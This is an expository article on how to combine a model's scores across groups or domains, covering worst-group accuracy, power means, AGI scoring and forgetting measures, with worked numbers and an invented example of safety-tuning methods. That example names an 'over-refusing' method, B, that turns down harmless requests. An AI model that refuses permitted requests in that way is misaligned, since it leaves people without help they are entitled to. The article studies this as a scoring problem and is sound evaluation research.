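The background classifier scores 0. WGA is the lowest accuracy a model can have if only the proportions of the groups change. A model's accuracy on any population is the average of its group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of that population. This average can't fall below the lowest group accuracy, and it equals that accuracy when the whole population belongs to the worst group.

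The measure became standard through group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), a training method that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a measure of error) over all examples, whereas Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group by giving more weight to high-loss groups during training. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first method of its kind.

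Researchers still use both Group DRO and worst-group accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applies Group DRO to models that make predictions from tables of data. In a simulation where two of four groups supplied 90% of the training data, the unadapted model averaged about 66% across the groups but scored about 31% in the worst one.

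### The average over held-out domains

In domain generalization, researchers usually average a method's results over the held-out sources instead of taking the lowest. Each test source is new to the model, whereas all four Waterbirds groups appear in the training data. Each result also comes from a different model, trained on every source except the one it is tested on. A developer would instead use a model trained on all the sources.

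The average fits poorly with the field's own aim. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* that researchers formally define the goal as low error in the worst possible domain, including domains nobody has tested. To check how well the average tracks that goal, they built 101 versions of a dataset of coloured digits, varying the link between colour and label from one extreme to the other, and measured the true worst case for 14 training methods. Across twelve set-ups, the rank correlation between the average and the true worst case ranged from 0.72 down to −0.46, where methods with a better average tended to do worse in the worst case.

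A minimum over the held-out domains would only partly fix this, because a model can do poorly on the same kind of image across domains. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, sorted the test images of five standard datasets by how closely a pretrained model matched each image to its label. After further training, accuracy was close to perfect on the best-matched images and sometimes almost zero on the worst-matched. Many of the worst-matched images had wrong labels, but every method still did poorly on weakly matched images after the researchers removed the most suspect ones. The datasets' domains are mostly styles such as sketches and photographs, so neither a mean nor a minimum over domains isolates this failure.

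### What the minimum blocks and what it permits

In the invented example, the lowest domain scores are 0.67 for A, 0.64 for C, 0.60 for the baseline and 0.45 for B. B now ranks last, and it stays there however much it gains in the three safety domains.

The minimum ranks C above the baseline, although C loses 0.24 on harmless requests and gains only 0.04 in each other domain. The arithmetic mean ranks this pair more sensibly, with C below the baseline. Under the minimum, a model's score in a stronger domain can fall to the level of the weakest without lowering its overall score. A method that improved on the baseline by 0.01 in each of the three weak domains could lose up to 0.29 on harmless requests and still rank higher. Under the arithmetic mean, a method with the same gains would rank higher only if it lost less than 0.03 on harmless requests.

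The minimum also stays the same when only the stronger domains improve. A model with scores of 0.60, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 ties with the baseline.

C is an extreme case of levelling down. The term comes from fairness research, where a developer can make a model treat groups more equally by making it worse for the groups it served best. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured this in models that predict facts such as income and employment from US census surveys. One method in the paper sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the groups' error rates match. The matched rates must be achievable for the group the model serves worst, so the method raises the other groups' error rates towards that level.

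Compared with ordinary training, this method lost 13.3 points of accuracy in both the whole population and the worst-off group. Some of that loss came from moving the cut-offs. In *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative cases, the losses were 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off group. Worst-group accuracy falls in such a case, whereas a score that measured only the gap between groups could improve. A check on overall accuracy would also catch nearly all of these cases. Among those where the method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least a point, only 1.7% stayed within a point of ordinary training's accuracy.

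Training for the worst group can lower accuracy in the stronger groups. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Group DRO raised accuracy for the minority groups of a dataset called Squares but reduced it for majority groups. The loss is often small, though. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) reports results on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the training data contain few blond men. Ordinary training reached 34.5% accuracy in the worst group and 95.5% on average, while Group DRO reached 88.4% and 93.2%.

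### Known groups of similar difficulty

WGA requires someone to choose the groups and label the test items by group, and the choice of groups changes the score. CivilComments, a set of online comments for detecting toxic language, records which identities each comment mentions. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) merge these identities into one attribute (any identity or none), while other researchers keep them separate. Merging them averages a model's failure on comments about one religion with its results on comments about every other identity.

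The groups also need to be about equally hard. If the highest achievable accuracy is low in one group, that group will be the worst for every model, and WGA will measure only that group. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) reports such a case in a comparison of prompts for MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, with ten genres as groups. One genre was the worst under every prompt, so a prompt could have lowered accuracy in the other nine to that genre's level without changing the score.

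Wrong labels can create such a ceiling. If 5% of a group's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95% on that group. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains incorrect labels and that they follow the standard practice of leaving them uncorrected.

### The lowest of several noisy scores

Suppose a test has ten groups of 100 items, and a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group. The measured accuracy of each group has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The lowest of ten independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value. The expected worst-group accuracy is therefore about 74%, although no group is truly below 80%. It would be about 70% with 100 groups of the same size, and about 78% with ten groups of 1,000 items.

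This bias affects the ranking because it varies between models. It is largest for models with even accuracy across groups, because any of their groups could score lowest by chance. A second model might have a true accuracy of 76% in one group and 95% in the other nine. Its weak group almost always scores lowest, so its expected WGA is about 76%. It will usually rank above the even model above, whose true worst-group accuracy is four points higher.

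Choosing the best of many candidates adds an error in the other direction. Marchenko and Somov took prompts that automated search methods had written for a language model, added some simple variants, and measured how much the best prompt raised the worst group's balanced accuracy. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points. When they simulated the case where no prompt was truly better than the original, the best of the 36 still gained 2.7 points on average through luck alone.

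They also isolated the effect of the number of groups. On the whole MultiNLI test, 17 of 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the original. They then split the same answers into ten random groups and compared the worst group under each prompt. By that measure, none of the 22 was significantly better, because each group had only a tenth of the test items and the uncertainty was about three times as large.

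The minimum can also understate a real gain. In a test on toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised balanced accuracy in Amharic, the worst language, by 6.1 points. German slipped slightly, within the range of chance, and became the new worst language, so the minimum rose by only 2.4 points, which wasn't significant. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting the gain in the initially worst group next to the change in the minimum.

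### Averaging the few worst groups

In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of increasing the number of groups. They redrew photographs in 20 visual styles, then combined K subjects with K styles to form K² groups, up to 144 groups at K = 12. In the training data, each subject appeared mostly in one style. As K grew, WGA on the texture and airplane datasets fell to nearly zero, even though accuracy over all groups stayed fairly high, and most training methods became hard to tell apart.

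Noise is only part of the reason, since a larger set of groups is also more likely to include one that is truly hard. Mussard and colleagues approximate the effect of noise by placing the expected minimum √(2 ln K²) standard deviations below the mean. This exaggerates the drop when there are few groups. For the ten groups above, it would give an expected minimum of 71%, not 74%.

A score near zero is a poor guide for an automated search over training settings, because most settings look equally bad. Mussard and colleagues proposed choosing the settings by the average of the three worst groups instead. They tested this on one training method, which cuts all groups to equal size. The table shows the final worst-group accuracy (%) with 64 groups for each validation score used to guide the search.

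| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.33 | 84.17 | 94.16 |
| Plants | 64.33 | 59.53 | 66.87 |
| Aerial images | 56.86 | 55.52 | 59.05 |
| Dogs | 31.15 | 34.86 | 34.34 |
| Airplanes | 19.84 | 21.46 | 22.73 |
| Textures | 5.42 | 4.30 | 6.63 |

The three-group average did better than the single worst group on five of the six datasets, though the differences for dogs and airplanes are within the margin of error. With 16 groups, it did better on only three of the six. On four datasets in the table, a search guided by overall accuracy found models with higher worst-group accuracy than a search guided by worst-group accuracy.

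Averaging over the worst groups gives a more stable score than using the single worst group, partly because the result is closer to the ordinary mean. Marchenko and Somov tried the mean of the worst quarter of groups and found that it was more consistent between two halves of the test. They think this is because it ranks prompts almost as the ordinary mean does, and they don't consider it a remedy.

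Averaging the two lowest scores also lets a gain in one domain offset a loss in another. In the invented example, this average is 0.60 for both B and the baseline, because B scores 0.15 higher in resistance to flattery and 0.15 lower in its worst domain. A quantile, such as the second-lowest score, is even riskier. B would rank first with 0.75, and would still rank first if it refused every harmless request.

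### Ties, gaps and shortfalls

Other variants still depend mainly on the worst domain but also take something else into account. The table gives their results for the invented example. Higher is better in the first column, and lower is better in the other two.

| | Lowest score | Worst error plus gap | Largest shortfall from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.67 | 0.435 | 0.02 |
| Method C | 0.64 | 0.370 | 0.24 |
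| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.00 |
| Method B | 0.45 | 0.815 | 0.45 |

The simplest addition is to break ties in the lowest score by comparing the models' second-lowest scores, then their third-lowest, and so on. Economists call this rule *leximin*. Improvement in any domain now counts, so the model with three scores of 0.99 beats the baseline. The order in the example doesn't change because no lowest scores tie there, so C still ranks above the baseline.

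Exact ties are rare in real test results, so a difference of 0.001 in the worst domain would usually decide which model ranks higher. Treating small differences as ties can create a cycle. Suppose three models have lowest scores of 0.600, 0.615 and 0.630 and second-lowest scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the evaluator ignores differences up to 0.02. The first model beats the second, and the second beats the third, because their lowest scores count as tied and the second-lowest score breaks the tie. But the third beats the first on its lowest score.

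Hwang and colleagues add the gap between the worst and best domains. Their score is an error, so lower is better:

worst error + (worst error − best error) / (N − 2)

The formula is meant to estimate the error in the worst untested domain. Suppose the errors over all possible domains span a range R, and the worst and best of the N tested domains each lie within R/N of the ends of that range. The true worst error is then at most the worst tested error plus R/N. The gap between the worst and best tested errors is at least R × (N − 2)/N, so R/N is at most that gap divided by N − 2. The true worst error is therefore at most the worst tested error plus the gap divided by N − 2. The derivation needs at least three domains, and with so few, the assumption about the ends of the range may well fail.

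Adding the gap between the highest and lowest error rates to the worst error rate can penalise a classifier that relies on an unstable cue. In three versions of the coloured-digit test, colour predicts the label 90%, 85% and 80% of the time, while shape predicts it 75% of the time in all three. A classifier that uses only colour has the better worst-case accuracy, 80% against 75%, but it would fail if the link between colour and label were reversed. With the gap added, the colour classifier scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and the shape classifier scores 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the shape classifier wins.

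The gap is useless on its own, because a model that guesses at random is about equally bad everywhere and has almost no gap. A score that combines the gap with the worst error can still rank bad models too high. In the invented example, C ranks first, ahead of A, because levelling down has almost closed its gap. A model that scored 0.50 in every domain would get a combined score of 0.50 and outrank the baseline, which is better in all four domains, so the rule violates weak Pareto. Hwang and colleagues designed the rule for one task in several settings, where a gap suggests that the model relies on a misleading feature, but a gap between honesty and harmless requests doesn't suggest this.

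The evidence for the combined score is moderate. Its rank correlation with the true worst case averaged 0.66 over three artificial datasets, compared with 0.59 for the worst error alone and 0.61 for the gap alone, but it was the best of the three scores on only one dataset. On more realistic images, it beat the ordinary average in all twelve main runs, but by less than 0.1 in nine of them.

The last variant compares each domain with a reference value and takes the largest shortfall. If all domains share one target, this gives the same ranking as the minimum. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, use a shared target of 90% for classifiers that return a set of possible labels, meaning the set should contain the right label 90% of the time. In one case the sets contained the right label for 89% of all Waterbirds test images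 but only 51% of waterbirds on land, 39 points below the target.

A separate reference for each domain can allow for differences in difficulty. If the reference is the baseline, only a model that improves in every domain can rank above it. This rule puts C well below the baseline, but it also puts A below it because of a loss of 0.02. The developer could instead use the best score that any of the four models reached in each domain. The largest shortfalls are then 0.29 for A, 0.34 for C, 0.38 for the baseline and 0.45 for B, the same order as under the minimum. This reference changes whenever someone adds a model with a new best score.

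### Better features or a shifted threshold

A rise in WGA may mean that a model has become better at telling the classes apart, or only that it predicts one class more often. On CelebA, a classifier that predicts "blond" more often will label more blond men correctly and more people with dark hair incorrectly, which raises WGA if blond men are the worst group.

Seo and Han took an ordinarily trained CelebA model and multiplied its scores for each class by a separate constant, without retraining. They chose the constants on validation data with group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 82.8%, about nine-tenths of the improvement that Group DRO achieved. The gain for blond men is real, but it comes from trading accuracy between classes, and the method is much simpler than the training methods used to raise the same score.

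Yang and colleagues had already warned against relying on WGA alone. They trained more than 10,000 models on twelve datasets and reported a fundamental trade-off between WGA and other measures, including worst-case precision. A model's precision for "blond", for example, is the share of its "blond" answers that are right, and it tends to fall when the model gives that answer more freely.

Hill and colleagues studied a method that changes more than a threshold but still leaves the features alone. It retrains only a network's last layer, using held-out data, and can raise WGA considerably. The gain came mainly from a better balance of groups in the held-out data, and retraining brought no improvement when the balance was the same as in the training data. The experiments didn't support their initial suspicion that using fresh data had a subtle effect. The network had apparently already learned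 the features needed for the minority groups, but its last layer relied too much on the misleading ones.

For the label sets that Octadion and colleagues studied, the choice of threshold mattered far more than the training method. When all groups shared one threshold, the share of the worst group's sets that contained the right label differed by up to 35.8 points between training methods. Giving each group its own threshold reduced that difference to at most 2.4 points.

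Marchenko and Somov tested the same question on prompts. On CivilComments, 31 of the 36 prompts significantly changed accuracy on whichever class the model handled worse, raising it in 14 cases and lowering it in 17. None significantly raised balanced accuracy over the whole test. The prompts had mostly made the model stricter or more lenient. Marchenko and Somov computed balanced accuracy within each group before taking the minimum, which stops most such shifts from counting as gains.

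The improvement in Amharic came from more than a change in how strict the model was. As a control, the researchers changed one line of the original prompt to make the model more or less strict. The optimised prompt scored 5.1 points above the best of these edits, with almost the same rate of false alarms. But when the researchers tested two other language models with the four prompts that had significantly improved the worst group, none of the gains held up, and two of the prompts significantly lowered the score of the group they had helped.

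## Geometric, harmonic and other means that penalise imbalance

The arithmetic mean drops by the same amount whichever domain loses a point, while the minimum depends only on the weakest domain. Between these two is a family of averages called the *power means*, which count every domain but give extra weight to the weak ones. The best known are the geometric and harmonic means.

### The power mean and its exchange rate

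The power mean of n domain scores x₁, …, xₙ with exponent p is

M_p = [(x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The power mean is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the n scores' reciprocals, when p = −1. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

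If a model has the same score in every domain, all these means are equal. Otherwise, M_p falls as p falls. Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, therefore measure imbalance by the distance between the arithmetic mean and the minimum.

The exchange rate between two domains takes three steps to derive:

1. A small change d in domain i changes M_p by about (1/n) × (xᵢ/M_p)^(p−1) × d.
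2. Suppose domain j loses a little and domain i gains just enough to keep M_p constant. The two effects are then equal in size, so 1/n and M_p cancel.
3. The gain in domain i must be (xⱼ/xᵢ)^(p−1) times as large as the loss in domain j.

In the invented example, the over-refusing method B scores 0.45 on harmless requests and 0.85 on honesty. If it loses one more point on harmless requests, then to keep the same overall score it must gain 1 point on honesty under the arithmetic mean, 1.9 under the geometric mean and 3.6 under the harmonic mean.

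The same formula makes losses in strong domains easy to offset. The baseline scores 0.90 on harmless requests and 0.60 on honesty. At those scores, a one-point loss on harmless requests can be offset by a gain in honesty of only 0.67 points under the geometric mean and 0.44 under the harmonic mean. Lowering the exponent to protect weak domains therefore also makes it easier to trade away performance in a strong one.

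### Which method wins under each mean

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.730 | 0.725 | 0.721 | 0.670 |
| Method B | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.450 |
| Baseline | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.655 | 0.600 |
| Method C | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.640 |

B still ranks first under the geometric mean, by 0.003. That lead is far smaller than the noise in most tests, and it would disappear if B scored 0.44 instead of 0.45 on harmless requests. Under the harmonic mean, A ranks first, and B would have to raise its score on harmless requests to about 0.50 to overtake it.

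Unlike the minimum, both means also rank C, the method that levels down, below the baseline. The harmonic mean therefore ranks both B and C sensibly.

That success depends on the particular scores. If B still scored 0.45 on harmless requests but had perfect scores in the three safety domains, its harmonic mean would be 0.766 and it would beat A. The penalty for one low score also shrinks as the number of domains grows. A model that scores 0.10 in one domain and 1.00 in all the others has a harmonic mean of 0.31 with four domains, 0.53 with ten and 0.92 with a hundred.

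A ranks above B at any exponent below about −0.11, and C overtakes the baseline at any exponent below about −2.25. Test results cannot determine the right exponent, because it expresses how much the developer minds a weak domain. The developer can choose it by considering a specific trade. If they would want at least five points of honesty, at a score of 0.85, in return for giving up one point on harmless requests, at a score of 0.45, solving the exchange-rate formula for p gives −1.53. But this exponent also fixes the rate for every other pair of scores, including pairs for which the developer might want a different rate.

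Mazziotta and Pareto avoid choosing an exponent by reporting an interval from the minimum to the arithmetic mean. If one model's minimum is higher than another's arithmetic mean, the first model ranks higher at every exponent up to 1. In the invented example, this test ranks only one pair, A above C, and the Pareto order also ranks only that pair.

### The Human Development Index and the price of a year of life

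The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 its publishers replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with the geometric mean. According to UNDP's *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010), the change was meant to reduce how far higher achievement in one dimension can make up for lower achievement in another.

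Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much annual income per person would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy after the index switched to the geometric mean. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, the figure was $0.51, so a policy that shortened average life by a year and raised annual income per person by 52 cents would have raised the country's score. In the richest countries, the figure was about $9,000. The switch lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

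Here again, a large loss in a strong domain lowers the score only slightly. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the index's minimum that income was by far its weakest dimension, so a tiny gain there offset a large loss in health. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a reply from the index's side, defends the change by arguing that people benefit more from an improvement in something when they have less of it. The principle is sensible, but it also produced the 51-cent figure. Ravallion suspected that the index's designers had not adequately considered which trades were acceptable.

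### Zero points and units

Ravallion's figure also depends on where the index puts zero. UNDP set zero at $163 of annual income and 20 years of life expectancy, values meant to represent subsistence. With a much lower income minimum, Zimbabwe's income score would have been further from zero and a year of life would have counted for more.

AI tests have the same problem. Suppose the honesty test in the invented example has two possible answers per question, so guessing scores 0.50. A developer might reasonably rescale the test so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. A's honesty score becomes 0.36 and B's becomes 0.70. The harmonic mean is now 0.583 for A and 0.666 for B, so B wins, although neither model has changed.

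Shifting a domain's zero can change the ranking by geometric mean too, but stretching its scale can't. If a developer doubles all the scores in one domain, every model's geometric mean rises by the same factor. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, showed that when each quantity has a true zero but the units aren't comparable, the geometric mean is the one that gives a ranking independent of the units. All the other power means need comparable units. If the developer records harmless requests in percent and the other domains as shares, B's reciprocal in that domain becomes 1/45, which is negligible next to 1/0.85, so the domain where B collapsed barely affects its harmonic mean.

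This property helps when measuring relative gains. Low baselines inflate Δm, the average relative change used in multi-task learning. If a developer instead takes the geometric mean of the ratios of new score to baseline score, the choice of baseline does not affect the ranking. By this measure, A improves on the invented baseline by 9.2% and B by 9.7%, compared with 9.4% and 20.0% under Δm.

A drawback of the geometric mean is that doubling one score always makes up for halving another. If a model's jailbreak refusal score rises from 0.02 to 0.04 while its score on harmless requests falls from 0.90 to 0.45, its overall score stays the same, though few people would consider that an even trade.

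All of this assumes that higher scores are better. For failure rates, the geometric mean rewards imbalance, because one very low rate pulls it down. B's failure rates have a geometric mean of 0.143, much better than A's 0.250, mainly because B fails on only 2% of jailbreaks. Mazziotta and Pareto recommend exponents above 1 when a high value is bad. With p = 2, A's average failure rate is 0.284, which is better than B's 0.311.

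### What to do with a score of zero

If a model scores zero in any domain, its geometric mean is zero, and so is its harmonic mean by the usual convention. A model that is perfect in nine domains and scores zero in the tenth therefore ties with one that scores zero in all ten. Negative scores are a worse problem, because the geometric mean has no sensible value for them. They occur on the scale that Chen, Wen and Kirchner use, where the untrained model scores 0 and every regression is therefore negative.

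A common fix is to replace zeros with a small positive constant, but the size of the constant then affects the result. With ten domains and one zero, making the constant ten times smaller lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth.

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the scores' logarithms, so economists face the same difficulty when they take logarithms of data that contain zeros. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen, 2022) considers the usual remedy of adding 1 before taking the logarithm. With this remedy, if a treatment moves some people from zero to a positive value, a researcher can get an average effect of any size by changing the units of measurement. This happens because a rise from zero has no percentage size, so the added constant determines one.

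### A measure averaged over many exponents

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati tries to avoid choosing a single exponent by averaging the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1. He uses data from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues adapted tests of human intelligence to AI. Their test has ten equally weighted domains, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and a score of 100% represents a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

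Fourati replaces zeros with a constant of 10⁻⁶ and reports these results, in percent:

| Exponent p | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

Most of GPT-5's fall from 58 to 24 comes from a single zero rather than from its overall balance. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories and at least 30 in every other domain. Because of that zero, its power mean is close to 0 at almost every negative exponent, so the negative half of the range contributes only about one of the 24 points. If Fourati had averaged over exponents from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would have scored about 46.

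The choice of constant also changes the score. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 with a constant of 10⁻⁶, but it would be 39 with 0.01 and 4 with 10⁻¹². Fourati's formula is written for scores from 0 to 100, but the published 16 matches scores from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-100 scale, a constant of 10⁻⁶ would give about 10.

Small improvements near zero have a very large effect on the new measure. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is in memory storage, from 0 to 30. Its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, to 61, while the new measure would rise from 24 to about 55. About two-fifths of that increase would come from the first percentage point, so a model that got one item in a hundred right by luck could rise from 24 to 36.

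Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead, since a system could score 90% overall but 0% on memory storage and so suffer from a kind of amnesia. If that system were perfect in the other nine domains, Fourati's measure would give it about 38. That low score is reasonable for someone who needs an AI to remember things from week to week. But the measure would also rank a model with 25% in every domain above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 beats that model in nine domains out of ten and would be far more useful for most purposes.

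Fourati supports GPT-5's score of 24 by noting that it is closer than 58 to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a different match.

How a test is divided into domains also affects the result. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is a weighted arithmetic mean of five parts, and GPT-5 scored zero on one part that carries a tenth of the weight. Using a geometric mean within the domain instead, Fourati gets 19% with weights and 5% without. Fourati concludes that the domain scores are inflated. One could also conclude that a geometric mean lowers the score when a test is divided more finely, since a zero is then more likely.

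The measure is more informative when there are no zeros. Fourati also applied it to 17 benchmarks on which Google had compared four models in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67, about five points below its arithmetic mean. In the published scores for the other models, GPT-5.1 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 of the 17 benchmarks and had the higher arithmetic mean, 58.2 against 56.5. But its geometric mean was lower, 39.7 against 42.3, because it scored 3.5% on a test of finding items on a computer screen, where Claude scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 would lead under both means. Someone choosing a model to operate a computer would want to know about that low score, but someone choosing one to answer questions could ignore it.

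### Newer profiles

These models are now old, and newer scores on the same ten domains are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the test still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, with GPT-5 at 57% after a small revision. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when run inside agent software. If so, the zero score that accounts for most of Fourati's result may already be out of date.

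Other tests suggest that models were still uneven in 2026. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that, on an adapted version of a standard adult IQ test, models scored at or above the 98th percentile of humans in verbal comprehension and working memory but below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems and found larger differences between cognitive capabilities than between model families.

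Some researchers no longer seek a single overall score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose ten faculties and report the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms on each. Prunty and colleagues combine capabilities only for a particular job. People who do that work, and so know what it needs, supply the weights that determine how much one capability can offset another. The weighted scores still allow this compensation, however, and don't test whether a system meets a minimum level.

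### Harmonic means in steering benchmarks

*Steering* changes a language model's output by altering its internal activity while it writes, for example to make it mention the Golden Gate Bridge. If the steering is too strong, the text may become incoherent or ignore the user's request. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, therefore uses a language model to give each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the intended concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three scores.

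The arithmetic mean would have rewarded leaving the model unsteered. An unsteered model normally writes fluent, relevant text that never mentions the concept, so it scores 0 for the concept and 2 each for fluency and relevance. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 1.33, which beats a steered reply that scores 1 on all three. Under the harmonic mean, the unsteered reply gets 0 and the steered one gets 1. A method that forces in the concept but makes the text incoherent also gets 0.

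When each score can only be 0, 1 or 2, the harmonic mean mainly penalises zeros. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, close to the arithmetic mean of 1.67. Starting from three 2s, lowering one score to 1 reduces the mean by 0.5, and lowering it to 0 reduces the mean by another 1.5. Confusing a 0 with a 1 therefore changes the result three times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2, and the judge isn't very reliable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites a check of AxBench's judge in which five people each rated 30 replies. The judge's correlation with the human ratings was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between the humans.

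The score also depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging over replies. Suppose half of a method's replies are fluent but irrelevant (2 for fluency, 0 for relevance) and the other half are relevant but garbled (0 for fluency, 2 for relevance). Average fluency and average relevance are both 1, so their harmonic mean is also 1, even though no reply is usable. *Steerable by Design* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of relevance and fluency for each reply and then averages the results, which would give this method 0.

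Like AxBench, this procedure penalises imbalance within each reply but lets high scores on some replies offset low scores on others. A method with perfect scores of 2 on half of its replies and zeros on the rest gets the same 1.0 as a method that scores 1 on every reply. For tests in which an attacker tries to remove the concept, *Steerable by Design* reports the concept and fluency scores separately to measure how much quality the attacker has to give up.

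## Backward transfer and forgetting in continual learning

All the rules so far combine a model's scores at one moment. In continual learning, evaluators also need to know how learning each new task changed the model's scores on earlier tasks. They usually measure this using a table of test results that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in 2017.

### The accuracy matrix

Suppose a model learns T tasks in order. After each task, the evaluator tests the model on all T tasks, including those it hasn't learned yet. The results form a matrix R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the model has learned task i. The diagonal entry R(j, j) is the accuracy on task j right after the model learned it.

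Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define three measures:

- *Final average accuracy* is (1/T) × Σⱼ R(T, j), the arithmetic mean of the last row.
- *Backward transfer* is (1/(T − 1)) × Σⱼ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over every task except the last. It is the average change on earlier tasks between the moment the model learned them and the end of training.
- *Forward transfer* is (1/(T − 1)) × Σⱼ [R(j − 1, j) − bⱼ], summed over every task except the first. Here bⱼ is the accuracy of an untrained network on task j, so forward transfer measures how far earlier tasks help with a task the model hasn't studied yet.

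Backward transfer uses the model's score right after learning each task as that task's baseline, so the measure is sensitive to how well the model first learned the task.

### Weak initial learning improves backward transfer

The table compares three invented learners on two tasks.

| | Task 1, after task 1 | Task 1, after task 2 | Task 2, after task 2 | Final average accuracy | Backward transfer |
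|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner P | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Learner S | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Learner Q | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

From best to worst, the order is S, Q, P by backward transfer and P, S, Q by final accuracy. Q does little better than guessing if each question has two possible answers, but it beats P on backward transfer because it had learned almost nothing it could forget.

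The two measures are linked by a simple identity:

final average accuracy = average of the diagonal + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer

The first term measures how well the model learned each task, and the second measures how its performance on those tasks changed afterwards. Backward transfer omits the first term, and final accuracy combines the two. An evaluator who has both backward transfer and final accuracy can calculate the average of the diagonal.

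Lopez-Paz and Ranzato advise preferring the model with higher backward and forward transfer when two models have similar final accuracy. By the identity, the model with higher backward transfer must have learned its tasks less well at first. It may still be the right choice if more tasks are coming, since a model that forgets less may keep more of its skills. If training is over, it is hard to see why it should matter how the model reached the same final accuracy.

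Their experiments include a real version of learner Q. They trained several methods on 20 tasks of recognising handwritten digits, with a different rotation in each task. One method gives every task its own small network and doesn't change that network after the task is over, so backward transfer is zero by design. With five passes over the data, it reached a final accuracy of 0.67. Their own method, GEM, had a slightly worse backward transfer of −0.02 but a final accuracy of 0.89.

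GEM's backward transfer was better, at +0.05, when it made only one pass over the data, but its final accuracy was then 0.86. The identity implies that its accuracy right after learning each task was about 0.81, compared with 0.91 after five passes. GEM forgot slightly more after five passes because it had learned the tasks much better in the first place.

One safeguard is to require some competence before measuring forgetting. In *The Art of Not Forgetting*, Atmuri, Kumar and Bhogarajula (2026) measured forgetting only in models that predicted text in every domain better than a simple table of which byte tends to follow which. Their first Transformer failed this check in every domain, so they discarded its result and trained it on more data. But the check requires little competence, and a model that barely passes can still have a backward transfer score that makes it look better than it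 is.

### Measuring forgetting from the best earlier score

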